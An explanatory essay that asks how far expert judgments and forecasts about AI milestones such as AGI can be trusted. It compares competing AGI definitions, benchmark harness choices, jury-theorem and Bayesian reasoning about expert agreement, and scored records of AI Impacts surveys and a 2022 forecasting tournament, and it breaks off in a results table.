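# Are experts reliable judges of AI capability milestones?

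## What a capability milestone is and who can declare it reached

A capability milestone is a stated level of AI performance that a system either has or has not reached, such as beating the world chess champion. The broadest milestone in common use is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ enough that a system can qualify under one and not another. Companies tend to announce that their own products have reached a milestone, and an arbiter then has to decide whether the claim is true. The arbiter is the person, group or procedure whose decision other people treat as settling the matter. For the largest claims, it is often unclear who the arbiter is. When OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI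 Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Without a test, people rely on what experts say, which can have significant consequences. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also decides when a company can say AGI has arrived, and that the timing affects valuations and can trigger or defer regulation.

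### Forecasts and verdicts

Experts can make a forecast about whether or when an AI system will reach a milestone, or give a verdict on whether a system already has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does both. It grades OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% means AGI, a verdict that doubters could check by running the tests again. It also forecasts that a score of 100% is unlikely within the next year, which nobody could yet check in October 2025.

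Judging whether a milestone has been reached requires access to the system, knowledge of the test and a clear understanding of the criterion. Forecasting requires a sense of how fast things change and how often similar predictions have come true. The same people can do one well and the other badly, as happened at the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that publishes the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Before the launch, its staff expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could solve. ARC Prize later reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that the model, in its stronger test set-up, had used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The wrong forecast is no reason to doubt the measurement, because the people who made the forecast also built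 the games, tested about 500 members of the public for comparison and published the result that proved them wrong.

Someone can be good at predicting when a milestone will be reached without being able to judge whether it has been. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on world events. One of them might predict very well whether mathematicians will accept an AI system's proof by a certain date, by looking at how often such proofs have held up and how quickly the systems are improving. But that skill would not qualify them to referee the proof. A mathematician who can find the gap in it, in turn, may not be able to predict when an AI system will produce a proof without gaps.

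### How much judgement a milestone needs

The rules of chess determine who wins, so when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, anyone who could follow the moves could confirm it. People went on arguing about the separate question of what the win meant for machine intelligence.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but interpreting its results still requires judgement about the set-up. Any test of a language model needs a harness, the software around the model that controls what it can remember, see and use. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, and its best score was 99.9%. Both numbers are correct, and whether Astra has solved ARC-AGI-3 depends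 on which conditions one thinks a system ought to face. ARC Prize reports both scores but thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. The human baseline also involves a choice. It is the median number of moves among players who finished a level, so it excludes people who gave up.

Exams that people mark require even more judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues accept a top mark in several Advanced Placement exams, taken by American secondary-school students, as proof of knowledge in a subject. In history, part of that mark comes from essays, on which two careful readers can disagree. Someone must also work out whether the system reasoned its way to the answer or its training data included something very similar, so Hendrycks and colleagues make credit conditional on checks for memorisation.

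Judges must choose a criterion for AGI before they can decide whether a system meets it. The AGI Society reviewed decades of proposals, from Turing's imitation game to a test in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and concluded that no generally accepted test exists. A perfect benchmark score does not settle whether AGI has been reached either. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, but the foundation had said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI.

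### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", though the company's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). The charter doesn't list the jobs that count, or specify how to measure "most" or who decides whether a system meets the definition. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) like the definition's focus on what a system does rather than how it works, but they see two problems. Some abilities that are part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only once people deploy it, so a law or a public backlash could keep a fully capable system from ever qualifying.

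ARC Prize rejects the economic approach. Its own definition, in *ARC-AGI Series*, is "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans", although ARC Prize (2025) had put the line at the point where no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI. The reasoning comes from the computer scientist François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill at a given task. A high score then reflects the developer's effort and money, and is little guide to how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for. A researcher studying intelligence should probably accept this objection, but a government worried about unemployment has less reason to, since workers can lose their jobs to a machine whether or not it learned efficiently.

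Morris and colleagues grade systems by breadth, which is either narrow or general, and by depth. Depth runs from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), "Expert" (the 90th) and "Virtuoso" (the 99th) to "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Deep Blue counts as a narrow Virtuoso. A general system must reach its level on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues regard "Competent AGI" as the closest match to most earlier uses of the term "AGI". They place OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at "Virtuoso AGI". They set no benchmark or pass mark, guessing only that the pass mark would be a very high percentage of tasks, probably below 100%. Google researchers addressed measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

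Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to a marking scheme. They define AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated person. They score systems on ten abilities, each worth 10%, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities. The ten include reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. These scores are a little less precise than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable and that different people could give the same system different scores.

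### One system, four verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that does most desk work better than 99% of the people who do it professionally, and works a full day without help. It can learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, but it forgets everything when a session ends. It gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, and zero on long-term memory storage. They discuss an almost identical case, a system that scores 90% but has a form of "amnesia".

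| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | It outperforms people at most paid work, if desk work makes up most of the total |
| Morris and colleagues | AGI, at Virtuoso level | It is at the 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks |
| ARC Prize | Not AGI | It can never acquire a skill that takes a person weeks of practice |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | It scores 90%, and AGI means 100% |

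Both passes are open to challenge. The first fails if "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The second could fail if some tasks, such as learning new skills, are compulsory, a question Morris and colleagues leave open. The system's developer might also try to make it pass the other two definitions by having it keep written notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object, because they regard such workarounds as "capability contortions", which use strengths in one area to hide a weakness in another.

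The definitions do not run from lenient to strict, so a cautious person cannot simply wait for the strictest one to be met. Suppose a second system has the all-round abilities, including memory, of a very well-educated adult with no trade or profession. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI, since they deliberately exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how from their definition. It would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it could not outperform people at specialised work such as accounting.

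Judgments of real systems also depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was supported only under a definition based on task performance. It was not supported under three others, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on jobs that AI had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, and newer systems might change it. People working for the same parent company have also judged the same generation of models differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, because they were general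 even when they were barely articulate. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, put the chatbots of 2023 on the lowest rung of their ladder.

### Who counts as an expert

Company researchers have the most information because they can use models that nobody outside the company has tried and can find out what went into the training data. Shortly after the September 2026 announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and credited it to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Independent mathematicians had not yet examined the proof. Outsiders could test only Astra, which, as the AGI Society observed, cannot necessarily do what the internal model can. But company researchers cannot easily be detached about their own company's product or get the same access to a rival's system.

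Outside evaluators, such as ARC Prize, can give competing systems the same test under the same conditions, using problems they keep from developers so that no model can have trained on them. But they see only what the company's interface returns. In the harness that produced the 99.9% score, Astra's reasoning passed from one move to the next in a form that ARC Prize could not read. The problems are also not fully secret, because an evaluator has to send them to the company's servers to run the test, which is why ARC Prize calls that set "semi-private".

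Academics in computer science, philosophy and psychology are often best placed to say what a result would have to show before it counted as general intelligence. But they seldom have privileged access, and testing is expensive. A single run of Astra on the semi-private games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. These academics also disagree about the concept, despite their expertise. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, concluded in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AI is already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. More test results would not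 obviously settle that dispute, because it is about what test results can establish.

Specialists in the field being tested notice things that the other groups miss. A mathematician can tell a new idea from a routine calculation, and a doctor can tell a safe recommendation from one that merely sounds right. Hendrycks's coauthors included Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human ability testing. But a specialist usually cannot tell whether an impressive answer was the first attempt or the best of a thousand, or whether the training data contained it.

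Forecasters have no special access to anything. What they can bring is a record, provided that someone has kept score.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities the forecaster stated and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain medical exam this year and a 30% chance that one will win a certain programming contest. If a system passes the exam and none wins the contest, the forecasts score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. If the reverse happens, they score 0.64 and 0.49, for an average of 0.565. Someone who answered 50% to both would score 0.25 in either case, which is worse than the first result but better than the second.

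Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30.

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome of 1 or 0, and for many milestones that outcome can only come from someone's verdict. Suppose a forecaster gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive by a certain date, and the forgetful office system is the best that anyone has built by then. The forecast scores an excellent 0.01 under OpenAI's definition but a very poor 0.81 under that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Careful organisers of forecasting tournaments therefore write a resolution criterion beforehand, a rule that sets which definition applies and who will apply it.

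## Theory: when agreement among experts is evidence

People who cannot follow a proof or inspect a model usually end up relying on someone who knows less, including themselves, if they reject the experts' view. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on combining forecasts, reports that experts have generally predicted better than novices, although large crowds of novices can rival them. Elaborate ways of weighting the experts, for instance by past performance, have improved only slightly on a plain average. A layperson who ignores the consensus and picks a favourite expert is therefore taking a risk for little likely gain. Averages do well because individual mistakes partly cancel, as when one researcher overrates a new model because it wrote her an elegant program and another underrates it because it failed his favourite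 puzzle.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave this argument an exact form in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. Condorcet proved that the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows, approaching 100%.

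The majority of a large group can be very reliable even when each judge is often wrong. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right when all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to about 65%. Adding up the cases in which more than half the judges are right gives about 75% for 11 judges and about 98% for 101.

The effect reverses if the judges are wrong more often than right. If each of 101 judges has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Judges could be wrong more often than right about an AI system whose fluent answers mislead most of the people who examine it.

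The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that adding weaker judges can also make a majority verdict less reliable. Suppose a mathematician who judges proofs correctly 90% of the time votes with two AI researchers who are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the mathematician's judgment alone is a better guide than the vote. A headcount of "AI experts" has the same weakness when few of them know the field the system is supposed to have mastered.

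### Shared error

The assumption that judges err independently is the hardest to defend. A secret ballot stops judges from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake if they have all read the same misleading report.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case is a group of n experts who each estimate a number, such as the year in which AI will reach some milestone. Suppose their errors have the same variance s², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent experts has an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

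m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, ten experts provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and 100 experts provide as much as 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The limit for a panel of any size is 1/r, which is also about 3.3. With r = 0.05, ten experts provide as much evidence as about seven independent ones, so a small panel with varied sources of information can easily provide more evidence than a large uniform one.

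Majority votes on yes-or-no questions have a similar ceiling. Suppose the evidence that all the judges rely on is sound in three cases out of four, and each judge is then right 70% of the time. In the fourth case the evidence is misleading, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 judges is right about 75% of the time, compared with 98% if they were independent. Adding more judges would not help, because the majority is nearly always wrong when the evidence misleads. The problem would also be hard to detect from the votes, since two of these judges agree 58% of the time, compared with 52% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

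AI experts share many sources of error. They consult the same benchmarks, so if a test's questions have leaked into a model's training data, everyone who trusts the score will overrate the model. Colleagues at one company see the same internal demonstrations and often own shares in the company. Researchers with similar training may share assumptions about what intelligence is and which failures matter. Most experts learn of a company's results from its own post or from news reports that repeat it. Critics can share errors too, because an example of a model failing at something simple may keep shaping their opinions long after newer models succeed at it.

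### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how someone who cannot judge the subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), and the agreement of other experts.

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. If a critic suggests that a model had already seen the exam questions, a company that describes how it checked for this has done better than one that only repeats the score. Goldman warns against reading much into a quick, smooth delivery, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses have that too. Companies with communications departments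 also respond quickly and smoothly.

Counting the experts on each side is less useful than it seems. Suppose X and Y both say that a system has reached a milestone, and call that claim H. Together their opinions should multiply the odds of H by

P(X says so | H)/P(X says so | not H) × P(Y agrees with X | H)/P(Y agrees with X | not H).

If Y agrees with X no matter what, the second fraction is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. A hundred commentators who repeat a company's announcement therefore add no evidence that it is true. A researcher who tries the model on new problems does add evidence, even if she first heard of the result from the company, because she could have found that the result was wrong.

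Goldman regards credentials as a form of agreement too, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. People judging AI milestones may have credentials in the wrong subject, such as a doctorate in machine learning when the question is whether a model diagnoses patients safely.

Outsiders can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence, and Goldman thinks it reasonable to prefer the expert with no interests at stake. A bias that runs through a whole field is a bigger problem, because the other experts an outsider might consult share it. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues expected specialists to have career incentives to exaggerate whatever makes their speciality important, so that experts on nuclear proliferation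 would see high risks of proliferation. People who study the dangers of advanced AI have a similar incentive to think that it is close, even if no AI company pays them.

Track records may be the best evidence of experts' reliability. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. Some AI milestones can be checked in the same way. A layperson who could not have predicted whether a machine would beat the world chess champion can read the result. AGI can't be checked this way, because people who watch the same system can still disagree about whether it qualifies.

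### When experts can trust their instincts

If an expert has no track record, one can still ask whether they have had a chance to learn. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, nevertheless agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with prompt and unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not meet both conditions, however experienced they are.

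These conditions help to settle the argument over whether experts in general judge better than novices. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among chess masters, mathematicians and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. So Mizrahi probably goes too far in arguing, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that under uncertainty experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases.

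A programmer who uses AI systems every day finds out within minutes whether the code they write runs, so her first impression of a new model's coding ability is some evidence of that ability. A mathematician who regularly checks AI-written proofs also gets clear feedback, but more slowly. No one has had this kind of practice at recognising AGI, because there is no agreed past case to learn from. Forecasting its arrival is even harder to learn, because feedback may take decades and the technology changes in the meantime.

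An expert can be skilled at one task but not at another that looks similar. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and their example is a financial analyst who can judge a firm's commercial prospects but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an engineer who can predict how a larger model will score on a test may have no special insight into whether it could replace an accountant. The engineer's confidence doesn't show whether they have that insight, because people tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Ten impressive demonstrations of one skill could easily make the engineer feel sure.

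Feedback can mislead when forecasters help cause the outcomes they predict. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A laboratory director who predicts that AI will master a certain benchmark within a year, and then assigns a team to train for it, is also likely to be right. That success would be weak evidence that the director can foresee progress nobody had arranged.

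### How much an interested announcement should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what an interest does to an announcement. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's system has reached some milestone. The company would announce it with probability 0.9 if it were real, but also with probability 0.6 if it were not. After the announcement, the probability that the milestone is real is

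(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27/0.69,

or about 39%. If the company would make a false announcement with probability only 0.1, the result is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%.

The company is equally likely to announce a real success in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how often it would announce one that was not real. Generous definitions, reporting the best of many attempts and sincere optimism would all raise the rate of false announcements, even if the company never lied.

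The eager company's silence is more informative than its announcements. It would stay silent with probability 0.1 if the milestone were real and 0.4 if it were not, so silence lowers the probability of the milestone from 30% to about 10%. Silence divides the odds by 4, while an announcement multiplies them by only 1.5. This is why statements against interest are stronger evidence. A company that wants people to believe in a milestone has little reason to deny it unless it has not been reached. The same applies to critics. If a critic would concede that a milestone was real with probability 0.4 if it was and 0.1 if it was not, the concession would raise the probability from 30% to about 63%, far more than the eager company's announcement would.

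The claim that serves a speaker's interests is not always obvious. As Aguilera Briones observed, declaring AGI can trigger regulation as well as raise a valuation, so a company might gain from denying it. A company's warning that its new model is dangerous also advertises the model's power, even though it looks like an admission against interest.

In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero considers situations in which every expert may have a bias or an interest, and suspects that most situations are like this. Ignoring everyone would be a mistake. A reader can work out how much weight to give each expert separately, giving the most to those who would be unlikely to say what they said if it were false.

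### When a consensus reflects knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Miller argues that agreement among many people is good evidence only when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Other possible explanations are luck, a common bias and convenience. An example of convenience is the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 report on atomic radiation, which leading geneticists signed despite major disagreements about safe levels. They worried that physicists would claim the subject unless geneticists presented a united front, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

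Miller sets three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of agreement among experts. The experts must mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence, several different lines of evidence must appear to agree, and the experts must be socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. The experts need not work in isolation, and Miller sees Goldman's stress on independent routes to a belief as weak on this point. Experts who criticise each other's work become less independent but may well reach a better conclusion.

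Different lines of evidence strengthen a claim because they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The case that AI can do the work of a software engineer would be strong if benchmark scores, the experience of working engineers and a comparison of finished projects all supported it. Ten benchmarks built from the same public code would be little more than one line of evidence, since a model might have memorised the answers to all of them.

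Miller defends the requirement for diverse experts with a thought experiment in which studies of several different kinds all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have supported every one of them. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the industry's money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. By the same reasoning, a consensus that AI matches doctors at diagnosis would be more convincing if it included academics without company funding, employees of rival developers and doctors who stand to lose work.

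Even a diverse group of experts can agree on a wrong conclusion, because different interests can favour the same one. For about thirty years most researchers believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. An influential 1954 paper had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacid treatment than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. Similarly, company employees who want a higher share price, safety researchers who want funding and journalists who want readers might have reasons to say AGI is near. Professionals guarding their status and academics committed to a rival theory might have reasons to say it is not.

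### Agreement on an undefined term

Of Miller's conditions, the one that claims about AGI most often fail is that experts mean the same thing. His example is the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo, whose final document won wide agreement partly because it left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so governments could accept the same wording without agreeing on what it meant.

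Suppose 100 experts know everything about the forgetful office system described earlier, which is AGI under two definitions and not under two others. Asked whether it is AGI, 70 say yes. They all agree on what the system can do, so the 70% only measures how many of them use the term in a way that covers it. If the figure was 40% a year earlier for a system with the same abilities, the increase reflects a change in how experts use the term. Condorcet's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that one answer is correct before anyone votes.

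A survey of this kind is still useful to someone who wants to know how experts use the word, such as a judge interpreting "AGI" in a contract. But it cannot show whether a system has an ability that the experts have not observed.

Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test" to detect ambiguous questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI reach AGI by 2030?" fails the test. "Will an AI system get full marks on this year's exam, under these conditions, by 31 December?" comes much closer to passing, though the conditions would have to be spelled out. Even Tetlock and colleagues had to consider complaints that one of their questions did not make clear what counted as a formally declared nuclear power.

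### The missing numbers

The percentages and correlations in these examples are invented. Theory shows how to combine such numbers, but estimating the real ones requires records of what experts and companies have said and what turned out to be true. Agreement alone is not enough, because ten experts who give the same answer may share either knowledge or a mistake. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert panels' answers with known outcomes and found that the level of agreement among experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

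There is also no accepted theory of how best to combine opinions. McAndrew and colleagues note that researchers instead compare methods by their accuracy, which again requires known outcomes. For company announcements, the crucial figure is how often a company claims a milestone it has not reached. To estimate it, someone other than the company has to identify and count the false claims. Without that count, two people who both see a 30% chance that a milestone has been reached can hear the same announcement, assume different rates of false claims, and correctly arrive at 39% and 79%.

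## Surveys and forecasting panels checked against what happened

Forecasts provide some evidence of how reliable experts are, because researchers have been asking AI experts for dated predictions for decades and some of the dates have passed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) mentions 19 surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1972. Most of the predicted years are still in the future. But several surveys also asked about smaller milestones, such as winning at poker or writing a school essay, and people have since checked those answers.

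### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that 352 replied (21%). Grace repeated the survey with the same wording in the summer of 2022, when about 740 replied (17%), only 45 of whom had also answered in 2016. Thousands of researchers answered a third round in 2023.

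People who think a lot about human-level AI may be more willing to answer an emailed survey about it. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, with a response rate of about 20%, and found no worrying differences between respondents and non-respondents. Their respondents did have fewer citations and were more likely to work in universities, so such surveys probably give too little weight to company researchers, who see the newest models first.

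Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways. She asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which she called high-level machine intelligence. She also asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, or full automation of labour. The table shows the years by which the typical respondent gave each a 50% chance of happening. The 2016 dates come from Alexander, and the later ones from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

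| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them in every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is generations later in all three surveys. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't explain the gap in 2016, because the question, as Alexander quotes it, was when machines "could be built" to do the work. Grace regarded the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing. The occupation question followed a list of specific jobs, which may have led respondents to picture the hardest job they could think of.

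Smaller changes of wording matter too. In 2016, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the probability within 40 years gave only 30%. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. Timelines were 57% shorter when people were given a probability and asked for a year than when they were given a year and asked for a probability.

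The forecast date for "every task" hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but between the 2022 and 2023 surveys it moved 13 years closer, and the date for "every occupation" moved 48 years closer. Revisions that large may be reasonable, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys and it surprised almost everyone. Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction. But survey respondents, traders and modellers all saw the same new AI systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be. The dates for "every task" and "every occupation" also still differ by 69 years, much more than the 13-year revision, even though the two questions are nearly equivalent.

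### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Grace also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being capable of each one. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, compared the median answers with what AI was publicly known to have done by February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the milestones by then, and judged that ten had been reached.

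| Experts' chance of the milestone by then | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded the forecasts to 10%, 50% or 90%. Of the 24 milestones rounded to 10%, six had happened. The squared errors add up to 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01 = 6.8, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. The rounding penalizes the experts, whose actual forecasts for many of those 24 milestones were between 10% and 50%.

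A score of 0.21 is slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Giving all 32 milestones a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215, although nobody could have known that share in 2016. The experts got the overall pace about right. Levermore found that their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything that much sooner.

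The experts also seem to have known something about which milestones would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles, with his rounding, is about 0.27. The experts' advantage over chance was therefore smaller than his comparison suggests.

The score also depends on Levermore's own judgments of which milestones had been reached. Grace had asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it tried, but Levermore could see only what laboratories had done and disclosed. He thought the true number of milestones reached could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Alexander's list of milestones reached matches Levermore's except that it includes writing a good high-school history essay. If Levermore had also counted the essay, the experts' score would have been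 0.24 instead of 0.21. They would have done worse than the fixed 31% guess and lost most of their lead over coin flips.

### Experts who missed what had already happened

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander counts nine milestones that arrived earlier than their median forecast, and says the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. He counts none that arrived later, but none could have, since the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five of the milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

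AI had already reached some of the milestones when Grace asked about them. In 2019 an AI system called Pluribus beat a group of poker players that included a World Series champion, and all three judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. The 2022 respondents predicted it for 2027. They also predicted 2025 for sorting unfamiliar objects into groups and for writing simple Python programs, both of which AI had done in 2021. Here the respondents misjudged what AI could already do rather than how it would progress, since anyone who knew the literature could have answered zero years. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. But they were just as wrong about the five ChatGPT milestones, where no such confusion was possible.

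Most of these respondents specialized in one area of machine learning, and an expert on computer vision has no reason to follow work on poker. So a large survey of AI researchers is not a good way to find out what AI can already do, unless the respondents have looked at the system they are asked about.

Alexander suspects that many experts choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, whatever the current year is. If so, the forecast dates should move later as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022 the median milestone date moved three years later, half the shift expected if experts had kept giving the same number of years. This makes the 2016 result less impressive, because people who always say "about six years" for moderately hard problems will seem to have predicted a breakthrough if they happen to say it six years beforehand.

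Earlier forecasters of human-level AI had a similar habit. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose work Sarma and colleagues cite, found that people tended to predict it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction. Forecasters who did this in the 1970s were much too optimistic, while the 2022 respondents were too pessimistic about language models. Because the habit can cause errors in either direction, moving every expert forecast earlier or later would not correct for it.

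### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Unlike AI Impacts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had a comparison group of skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, who tried to persuade each other as well as to forecast accurately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

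Four of those concerned AI performance: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

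| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
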